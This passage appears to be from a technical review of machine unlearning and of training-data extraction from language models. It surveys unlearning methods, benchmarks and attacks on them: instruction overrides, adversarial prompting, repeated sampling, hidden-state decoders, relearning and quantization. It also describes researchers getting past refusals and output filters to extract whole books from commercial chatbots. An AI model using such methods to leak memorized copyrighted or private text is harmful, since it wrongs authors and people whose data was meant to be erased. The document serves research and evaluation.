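Here f(y) is the probability the model assigns to the passage, f₀(y) is that probability before unlearning, and β is a hyperparameter. At the start, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the push falls to about 2% of that strength once each token of a 50-token passage has become 2.5 times less probable. NPO still did heavy damage to the same Pythia model, raising its perplexity to 491. SimNPO, a variant, does not need the original model's probabilities.

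Representation misdirection (RMU) trains the activations at certain layers to point in a random direction on forget-set text and to stay close to the original model's activations on retain-set text. Other methods teach the model to give a substitute answer or say "I don't know". Editing methods such as BalancedSubnet delete weights.

### What success would mean

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, so the ideal result is a model retrained on everything else. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behavior that those examples represent, so the ideal result is a model that never trained on any instance of it.

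Despite its name, certified unlearning guarantees only untraining, which removes the influence of the forget set but not of copies left outside it. A novelist who complains that a model recites her book wants unlearning, and untraining achieves this only if the forget set includes every copy.

Neither goal requires the model to fail every question about the forgotten material. A model retrained without it still gets some answers right by guessing or by generalizing from other text, and a successfully unlearned model should get them right about as often. If an attack recovers 20% of the answers, the model may therefore have guessed or inferred all of them.

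Retraining a large language model for comparison usually costs too much, so researchers rely on a few smaller benchmarks:

- TOFU tests whether a model can forget some of 200 invented authors after fine-tuning on questions about all of them, as in the Nullify experiment.
- MUSE-News uses BBC articles. One test gives the model the start of an article and compares its continuation with the original. Another asks questions about the articles.
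- WMDP asks about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, mostly through multiple-choice questions.

Only the continuation test in MUSE-News measures verbatim reproduction of text. TOFU and MUSE-News also insert the material by fine-tuning, and a model may store it differently from text memorized in pretraining. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports some evidence of this. A probe that recognized naturally memorized text in the small Pythia model did no better than chance on a string added by fine-tuning.

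### Prompting

Prompt-based unlearning leaves the weights unchanged and adds an instruction or some examples to every prompt. It takes little compute but is easy to undo. *DUET* (2026) describes a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter. An added prefix reduced the model's score from about 40 to 4.5, but a user prompt that overrode earlier instructions brought it back to 37.6. When the researchers instead trained the model to behave as if the prefix were there, the same attack raised its score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This was an easy test for the trained model because the attack targeted a prefix it didn't have.

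*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompt-based methods with four fine-tuning methods on TOFU. Its main measure, Forget Quality, is close to 1 when the model's behavior statistically resembles that of a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. Both prompt-based methods scored below 0.01 when suppressing 20 authors. NPO, SimNPO and a related method, AltPO, scored above 0.94, and RMU scored 0.58.

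The team then attacked only the fine-tuned models, using a second language model to write and refine adversarial prompts. By their measure, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning. The threshold for success was low, so these rates don't establish that unlearning failed almost completely. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. TOFU answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so a response with the wrong birthplace can still match most of the correct answer.

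Gupta and colleagues support the judge by showing that its scores closely follow ROUGE-L. This is weak support because ROUGE-L has the same weakness on TOFU, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k*. In a manual check of ten responses, the judge agreed with a person on seven, and in two of the other three it counted a false answer as a leak. The team also didn't attack a retrained model. The experiment does show that a model with a high Forget Quality can still have real leaks. SimNPO scored 0.999 with two forgotten authors, yet one prompt made it state an author's birthplace exactly.

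Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, used a similar attack on seven fine-tuned methods. A second model rewrote each question many times, keeping the versions that leaked most. These are the shares of 400 TOFU questions for which they obtained the hidden answer from four of the methods:

| Method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | Adaptive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
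| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.25% | 60.0% |

SimNPO was much easier to attack than NPO, although plain questions alone would have made it look safer. But the attacking model knew the hidden answer and could have put hints in its prompts. A real attacker would not already know the answer. Rybak and colleagues also had no retrained model to attack, so the table is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much an outsider could recover.

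*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) includes one of the few prompting tests with verbatim text. The researchers made models memorize one secret that followed its document's own opening and another that came after a separate trigger. They then applied GradDiff or NPO until the secrets counted as forgotten under a standard check. Extraction of the first secret fell from 92% to 2% on a Pythia model and from 83% to 12% on a Qwen model, but the trigger still produced the second secret every time.

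The researchers built that trigger deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary documents. But a passage that several websites quote in different contexts might also have more than one prefix that makes the model reproduce it.

Unlearning can also reveal what a developer removed. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied methods that teach a model to refuse questions about forgotten people or subjects. Using only prompts and the retained data, they identified the forgotten subjects with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, though they did not recover the private answers. Still, someone who asks a company to erase their data may not want strangers to know they asked. Output filters have a similar problem.

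### Repeated sampling

An unlearned model may give a safe answer most of the time and the forgotten one occasionally. In November 2025, Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed Leak@k to measure how the risk grows when a user asks the same question k times. Each answer gets a score S from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and Leak@k is the expected score of the worst one:

Leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

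To estimate this, they generated n = 200 answers to each question. If every score is either 0 or 1 and c of the answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose two of the 200 answers leak. A user who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing a leak, and a user who asks 128 times has an 87% chance.

The measure was applied to TOFU, MUSE-News and WMDP. The TOFU results below come from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with unrestricted random sampling. Here, an answer counts as a leak if a natural language inference model classifies it as entailing the correct answer.

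| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget, but the retrained model's results suggest a milder conclusion. That model never trained on the forgotten authors, yet it gave a correct answer within 128 attempts 62% of the time. NPO and GradDiff leaked more than that, so they left some of the information in the model. LoUK and BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model at every number of samples, so by this measure they met the standard for untraining.

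One question in MUSE-News is which number will replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The retrained model guessed the answer, 669, within 64 attempts. A name, a phone number or 50 tokens of prose would be much harder to guess, so Leak@k is a more reliable sign of memorization when the answer is long or unusual.

The team's own method, RULE, repeatedly samples answers from the partly unlearned model, expands the forget set with those that leak, and trains again. On TOFU, it almost eliminated correct answers about the forgotten authors without making the model worse on the retained ones. The resulting model leaked far less than the retrained model. This goes further than untraining requires, and the difference might itself show which authors the developer removed.

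RULE did less well on MUSE-News. Its score for overlap with the correct keywords rose from 0.15 with one sample to 0.68 with 128, while NPO's rose from 0.23 to 0.94. RULE also reduced the score on retained articles from 0.32 to 0.20.

A low score can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model. On WMDP's biology questions, the model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26%, about what guessing among four options would give, however many samples the researchers drew. When they asked it to answer in its own words, it wrote gibberish.

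When sampling was restricted to the most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU barely increased with the number of attempts, even at a high temperature, but someone who has the weights can remove that restriction. All these tests used questions. None measured the probability that an unlearned model would generate a whole passage, which Hayes and colleagues measured for ordinary models, so the risk of verbatim extraction by sampling remains poorly known.

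### Reading the hidden states

An attacker with the weights can also search the model's hidden states for material it was meant to forget. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026), from the same group, begins with a proof that information can remain in a model's hidden states even when its output doesn't reveal it.

The last step of the network turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. Some changes to the hidden state raise all the scores by nearly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Suppose the model encodes a secret S by how far its hidden state lies along such a direction. Under the proof's assumptions, the information about the secret that is visible in the next token is at most

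ε² × Var(μ_S)

Here μ_S is the average position along that direction for a given secret, and ε measures how unevenly a step in that direction changes the token scores. If ε is zero, the next token reveals nothing about the secret through this direction, but the hidden state can still carry any amount of information about it. The proof shows that unlearning could work by hiding information this way, and the researchers then tested whether real methods do.

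Researchers trained a separate decoder on the hidden states at each layer of an unlearned model, using 80% of the forget set, and tested it on the other 20%. On MUSE-News, the unlearned models' own continuations had almost no verbatim overlap with the articles, but the decoders recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. On WMDP, RMU had looked strong when earlier researchers used a simple classifier to read the model's hidden states, but a decoder that could write free text recovered much more.

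To train such a decoder, an attacker would need the weights and much of the forgotten material. The study didn't run the decoders on a retrained model. A decoder trained on BBC articles learns how they are usually written, so its output would share some wording with the test articles even if the model had never seen them. The results are good evidence that outputs can understate what a model retains, but they don't show how much of the recovered text came from memory.

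The proposed repair, called PARS, trains the model against such decoders. It minimizes

L_f + αL_r − βL_p

where L_f is the NPO loss on the forget set, L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and L_p is the average loss of the best available decoders at several layers. The minus sign rewards the model for making those decoders fail. PARS added about two hours to training on each benchmark and needed 15–50% more GPU memory.

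Training against a probe can appear to succeed when it hasn't, as *Probe-Geometry Alignment* found with a similar method. After training, a new probe classified every held-out sequence wrongly at the deepest layer of the small Pythia model. Reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, so an auditor who took zero accuracy for complete erasure would be mistaken. A probe that averaged the signals over all tokens also detected most of the memorized text, because the method had changed the signals only at the last token. PARS could have a similar weakness against kinds of decoders that it didn't train against.

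### Further training

In a relearning attack, the attacker briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the forgotten material returns. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports a controlled test on a very small network, with about 810,000 weights, that was trained to recite a planted secret and then edited until it stopped. One step of training on the secret brought it back. Edits to other parts of the network lasted two or three steps. The unedited model took two steps by the same count, even though it could already recite the secret, so the exact numbers mean little.

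The secret did not return when the researchers trained the edited model on unrelated text for 50 steps, and its probability stayed below 0.3%. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking. The small network held one artificial secret and the training was short, so the result is weak evidence that unlearned text in a large model would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

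The direct attack is also less alarming than it sounds, because the attacker had to know the secret to train on it. A more realistic attacker has part of a text and wants the rest. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested something closer to this on MUSE-News by fine-tuning unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are for verbatim continuations and for questions about the same articles:

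| Method | Verbatim, before attack | Verbatim, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

Before the attack, NPO had almost eliminated verbatim continuations, though the model kept about two thirds of its score on questions. This might have satisfied a publisher worried about copying, but it would not have satisfied a person who wanted private facts removed. After the attack, most of the verbatim score came back.

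A ROUGE-L score of zero before the attack is suspicious, since even unrelated passages scored about 0.18 in Xu and colleagues' tests. A model whose output shares almost nothing with the original passage is probably producing broken text, and a little fine-tuning may partly restore its ability to produce coherent text as well as the memorized passage.

Recovery alone also can't explain some of the scores after the attack. The models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO scored well above the model that had never gone through unlearning, so they must have learned some of the text during the attack. The researchers didn't apply the same fine-tuning to a retrained model, which would have shown how much any model learns from it.

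SAM and PARS were meant to do better. SAM trains the model so that forgetting survives small, deliberately harmful changes to the weights, but in this test it offered no real advantage over plain NPO. PARS ended with a verbatim score 35% lower than SAM's according to the paper's table, although the paper's text gives 61%. On TOFU, PARS started with fewer correct answers than NPO, but after relearning both scored 20.4. PARS therefore seems to slow the return of verbatim news text, but there is less evidence that it helps with facts.

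### Rounding the weights

An attacker may not need to train the model to reverse unlearning. People who run open-weight models on their own computers routinely quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* cites an experiment by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues in which quantization alone reversed unlearning.

Rounding a model's weights to 4-bit numbers can erase the changes made by unlearning, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Suppose the nearest values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. Unlearning methods are designed to preserve the model's other abilities, which favors small changes to the weights, and these are the most likely to be lost in rounding.

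This attack requires the model's weights but none of the forgotten text. Someone can also cause the same effect by accident if they quantize a model without knowing that its developer had removed anything. Developers can check for this by quantizing the model themselves before release.

Zhang's group also proposed a method called SURE. On MUSE-News, SURE cut the verbatim score to zero, but a relearning attack raised the score to 39.5, only slightly below NPO's 41.5.

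### Distilling into a new network

The most promising defense against relearning is to replace the old weights through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's token probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student that started from random weights and learned from an unlearned teacher would avoid picking up the abilities the teacher had forgotten.

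"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" first tested the best case for unlearning, in which a model behaves almost exactly like one that never saw the unwanted data. A 100-million-parameter model was trained on English and Korean text, and an otherwise similar one on English alone. The bilingual model was then trained to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost the same. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

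This experiment includes the comparison that the MUSE-News attack lacked. The models behaved alike before the attack, but the old weights still made relearning faster. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* found something similar with planted text. A small model that had memorized nine sequences was trained to imitate one that had memorized none. It almost stopped reciting the sequences, but a probe at its best layer still recognized memorized sequences with 92% accuracy, compared with 66% in the model it was imitating.

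Developers don't normally have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues also used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers. Students that started from random weights resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. Results were worse with a poor teacher. In an experiment that tried to remove multiplication and division, the RMU teacher got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, and its student resisted relearning less well than the other students.

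Training a new network from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. It starts the student at

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 the student keeps all the old weights, and at α = 1 it keeps none. More damage takes longer to repair but makes relearning harder. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

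That saves little for a developer who must answer a deletion request about one article. UNDO's larger advantage is that it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires the developer to find everything that should be removed. Developers who already distill large models into smaller ones could add unlearning beforehand with little extra work.

These experiments removed a language and arithmetic skills, not particular passages. Distillation may also work for verbatim text, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than the original tokens. But if the teacher still reproduces a passage in some context, and that context appears in the distillation data, the student could relearn the passage. Text like the planted secret, which the model still produced when given its trigger, might be relearned this way.

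## Extraction from aligned and deployed models

Most unlearning methods start from a list of text to remove. Companies that run commercial chatbots also rely on broader safeguards against recitation: alignment training, instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and output filters. Alignment training changes the weights, as unlearning does, but it teaches general habits instead of targeting particular text. Much of the evidence on how well those habits prevent recitation comes from attacks on commercial systems. The weights and training data of these systems are secret, so it is often harder to tell why an attack worked than in the experiments described so far.

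### How alignment training reduces recitation

If a user enters the first line of a novel, a model that has only been pretrained may recite the second, while a chatbot is more likely to discuss the book or ask what the user wants. Alignment training can therefore reduce recitation even when it wasn't designed to.

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3 8B, a chatbot based on it. Each model received the openings of web and book passages, and a passage counted as extracted if the model's continuation had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. The extraction rate was 33.4% for the original model and 19.9% for the chatbot on web passages, and about 16% and 1.2% on book passages.

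The team then trained both models specifically against copying. Their method, paraphrase preference optimization or ParaPO, works as follows:

1. The developer gives the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and keeps the 16,000 passages that it continues most accurately.
2. A larger model rewrites each of these passages in different words.
3. The training algorithm teaches the model to prefer the paraphrase, y, to the original, x, by minimizing

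−log σ(β log[f(y) ÷ f₀(y)] − β log[f(x) ÷ f₀(x)])

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to a text, f₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and β is a setting. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

The method depends on using passages that the model has memorized. When the researchers used random web passages instead, Llama still completed 12.6% of the book passages, compared with 1.6% after the normal version. They suggest that the model can learn the distinction more easily when it has memorized only one of the two texts. The effect also generalized to new text. Among 10,000 documents outside the training set, many of the most probable became noticeably less probable, while most of the others hardly changed.

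The table compares ParaPO with NPO, the unlearning method described earlier. The researchers applied NPO to the test books themselves. The creative writing column gives the share of 11-token runs in stories, poems and speeches that also occur in The Pile. The last column shows how often the model could quote the opening of a public-domain book or poem on request.

| Model | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Quotations |
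|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama with NPO | 28.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama with ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Tulu, told not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Tulu with switchable ParaPO, copying off | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Tulu with switchable ParaPO, copying on | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

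NPO stopped the model from reciting the test books but did much less to reduce other copying, and it reduced the model's ability to quote by about a third. ParaPO reduced copying everywhere, including from books it had never trained on, but it nearly eliminated the ability to quote and lowered Llama's math score from 58.0 to 53.5.

The switchable version addresses the loss of quotations. During training, half of the pairs, on average, included an instruction that allowed copying, and for those the algorithm rewarded the original passage instead of the paraphrase. The finished model's extraction rate on web passages was 7.6% with copying off and 16.1% with copying on, although the weights were identical. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model still stores the memorized text and learns when not to output it.

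Controlling copying through an instruction is useful in a hosted chatbot, where the company sets the instruction. It offers no protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can turn copying on. The evaluation used passage openings and ordinary writing requests, so it shows how ParaPO affects accidental copying and the easiest kind of deliberate extraction. It doesn't show whether the model would still avoid copying under adversarial prompting or after further fine-tuning. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, and larger models usually memorize more text.

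### The first large attack on a production model

The 2023 divergence attack by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues was the first large demonstration that someone could extract training data from a commercial chatbot despite its alignment training. It used adversarial prompts and required only the ability to send messages to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

The attackers didn't need to know any of the text in advance. *Extracting books from production language models*, by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, describes the prompts as unrelated to the passages that came out. The researchers could not check the output against OpenAI's training data, so they compared it with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or several hundred words.

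The same group later fine-tuned production models to continue text as base models do, and again recovered short passages. Both results show that alignment training had left memorized text in the weights. But an attacker could not choose which text the divergence attack produced, so it is weak evidence about how much of any particular work could be extracted.

### Whole books from four commercial systems

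Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. They chose the books mostly because earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily.

The only text the researchers supplied from each book was a sentence or two from the beginning, after which they repeatedly asked for more. Gemini and Grok complied directly, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used automated adversarial prompting to get past the refusals.

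To measure the result, they needed a test that would tolerate small errors in a very long output without counting chance resemblances. They called it near-verbatim recall:

1. Software finds the longest run of words that appears in both the book and the output, then does the same for the text on either side, and so on.
2. It joins neighboring runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words.
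3. It joins the remaining runs again, this time across gaps of up to ten words, and discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It divides the number of matching words that remain by the number of words in the book.

The test excludes any passage shorter than 100 words, and may exclude a longer one if it appears in the wrong place. This strictness matters because nobody outside these companies knows exactly what the models trained on, and memorization is the only plausible explanation for a near-exact match of 100 words. As a check, the team also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training, and the first step failed on every model.

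These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the requests for more text.

| System | Recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most experiments on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and no system produced any of *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, of which only *1984* is still under US copyright.

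Low percentages can still represent a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, was about 3,700. GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output reused the characters and scenes in different words, and a publisher might object to that too.

The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each of the four systems to recover as much as they could, and mostly reported the best single run, so the table does not rank the systems. They explicitly decline to conclude that Claude memorized more than the others or that GPT-4.1 is safer.

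GPT-4.1's low score of 4.0% is a poor measure of how much the model had memorized. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue, but a more intensive attack that started again from the first sentence of every chapter recovered more of the text. The refusal helps against casual users, but the passages it withheld were still in the weights.

Output filters didn't stop the attack either. After adjusting their procedure to avoid the filters, the researchers often made hundreds of requests for a single book without triggering one. They told the companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended in December, the attack still worked on some of the systems.

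### Fine-tuning on other authors' books

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can extract text from a book without prompting the model with the book's opening. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a company might reasonably do to build a writing assistant. They fine-tuned the first two through OpenAI's and Google's own services. They then gave the models summaries of books excluded from the fine-tuning data and checked whether the models reproduced the original wording.

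The study covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the models were fine-tuned on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, they were fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami. The fine-tuning could not have taught the models the text of *Twilight* or *Sapiens*, because neither book was in the data.

The team measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words in any output. They generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and removed phrases that also appeared in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35.2% for the same-author books and 48.5% for the Murakami experiment.

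Coverage is a much looser measure than near-verbatim recall, since five-word runs are often ordinary phrases. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. This works out at roughly 3% of a typical book in long passages. The books also varied enormously. These are some of the results for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami:

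| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest match in one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 words |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words |

*The Client* and *Between the World and Me* have similar coverage, but the model reproduced hundreds of consecutive words from one and never more than 20 from the other. Coverage can therefore be nearly 50% with almost no extraction in the usual sense, so long matches are much better evidence of extraction.

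To estimate how much coverage to expect by chance, Liu and colleagues compared books with the fine-tuned models' outputs for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored on the right books before fine-tuning, so part of the increase comes from the models learning to write more like novelists.

The true chance level may be even higher, because a model given a detailed summary of the right book could produce some of its phrases without having trained on it, whereas an unrelated book has different characters and events. A stricter control would use summaries of a new novel that no model could have trained on. However, the researchers found almost no correlation between how much wording a summary shared with the original and how long the matches were.

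The choice of fine-tuning text also affected extraction. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels reproduced *The Handmaid's Tale* about as well as those fine-tuned on Murakami. Models fine-tuned on the same number of synthetic stories, written by another language model, gained little coverage and produced almost no long matches. The task was the same, so learning to expand summaries was not enough to make the models reproduce the book.

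The team argues that training again on familiar text reactivates other text learned in pretraining, and that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data while the synthetic stories were not. This may be right, but the synthetic stories also differed from published fiction in style. Training a model to write like another language model could make it less likely to reproduce Margaret Atwood's wording, whatever was in its pretraining data. Training on fiction written by people too recently to be in the pretraining data would separate the two explanations. The comparison also used only one test book.

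The models probably trained on complete copies of the books. On average, 61% of the 50 longest passages recovered from each book appeared in neither of two web datasets, which together contain more than 8 trillion tokens. But 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirated collections. An obvious first step for a developer trying to prevent such extraction would be to leave these collections out of the training data.

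It would probably not be enough for the most popular books. When the search ignored capitalization and punctuation, the share of missing passages fell to about 26%, so most of the recovered text was also on the open web in some form. Books with more ratings on Goodreads also tended to have higher coverage.

### Before and after alignment training

The clearest evidence in the study comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both the original model and the version with alignment training. For GPT-4o and Gemini, outsiders can see only the finished product. With Llama, the researchers could measure the same books at three stages:

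| Stage | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Original model | Up to 92.0% |
| After alignment training | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The ranges cover different books. The original model also produced matching text up to 2,680 words long. After alignment training, coverage was close to chance, so someone who tested only the aligned model could easily have concluded that it had not memorized the books.

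The last row indicates that alignment training left the memorized text in the model's weights, in a form that ordinary prompts didn't reach. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels could not have put the text of the other authors' books back, because his novels don't contain it. The experiment even recovered much of two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

This is stronger evidence that memorized text was hidden rather than removed than the relearning attacks on unlearned models described earlier. In the MUSE-News attack, the attacker fine-tuned the model on part of the text it was supposed to have forgotten, so some of the recovery may have been new learning. In this attack, the attacker supplied none of the protected text except the little that remained in the summaries.

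The highest coverage after fine-tuning was about 12 percentage points below the original model's highest, so the experiment doesn't show that all the text survived. Alignment training may have erased some passages, or a different kind of fine-tuning might have recovered them. The lower end of the final range, 49.7%, is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the matches were, as *The Client* shows.

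Llama's alignment training was meant to produce a helpful assistant, so the result does not test methods designed to suppress memorized text. ParaPO or unlearning might make the text harder to recover, but there is little reason to expect ParaPO to erase it, given how easily its switchable version turned copying back on. As far as the evidence here shows, nobody has yet run the Murakami experiment on a model trained with ParaPO or unlearning, or on one pretrained with the goldfish loss, which would be the more informative comparison.

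The two book studies tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and the results may not apply to the newer models that all of these companies have since released. Newer models could recite less because their developers changed the training data or improved the safeguards, or more because they have greater capacity to memorize. If a company only trained its model to refuse more reliably, the model would probably resist the first attack better than the second, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

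### Regurgitation in ordinary use

Few people use a chatbot the way these researchers did, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book. In its defense against the New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI argues more broadly that real users almost never receive memorized text.

The evidence is a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judge, Sidney Stein, upheld an order to produce all 20 million. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, as it explains on its web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

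The widely quoted rate of 0.00012% comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the publishers' cases on September 4. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, about one in every 830,000 conversations. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that in the authors' case, OpenAI put the rate for books at no more than 0.00007%, with the regurgitated passages typically a few dozen words long.

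The publishers' own experts found similar rates, ranging from 0.00011% for the Times to 0.000002% for The Intercept (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining regurgitation*). The Intercept figure would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so it must be based on a different total or be wrong. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words, close to the minimum length researchers usually accept as evidence of extraction.

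The publishers dispute whether the sample is reliable. In July 2026, The New York Times asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that the company had failed to preserve output logs and had violated court orders (*NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). The newspaper also asked the court to find that the logs contain substantial regurgitation, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. If conversations with copied text were more likely to be missing, the true rate would be higher than 0.00012%.

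Even an accurate rate would measure the behavior of the whole product, including its filters and refusals, rather than how much text the weights contain. It would also depend on what people asked for, and most conversations have nothing to do with newspaper articles. A rate as low as 0.00012% would still mean about 1,200 cases in a billion conversations.

The publishers' experts also tried to extract articles deliberately, using more than 250 million prompts on models and settings that were partly unavailable to the public. According to Rijo, they obtained some text from fewer than 2.6% of the works at issue, and on average less than 4.4% of each. The publishers have identified more than 10.8 million works. If the 2.6% refers to all of them, the upper limit is about 280,000 works.

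Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative, an important question under US fair use law, by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) supports neither side in the OpenAI cases. It relies on earlier cases about search engines and plagiarism detectors, which Sag reads as allowing copying that never communicates the author's expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market. On this view, text that emerges only after millions of adversarial prompts should count for little.

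The argument is reasonable for a newspaper article that no ordinary reader would try to extract, but the line between an attack and ordinary use is not always clear. Gemini and Grok output most of *Harry Potter* without any adversarial prompting, for less than ten dollars. Fine-tuning a model on novels is also a normal commercial activity, and a writer who does it may get someone else's sentences without asking for them. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the part summarized, which a user could not easily notice.

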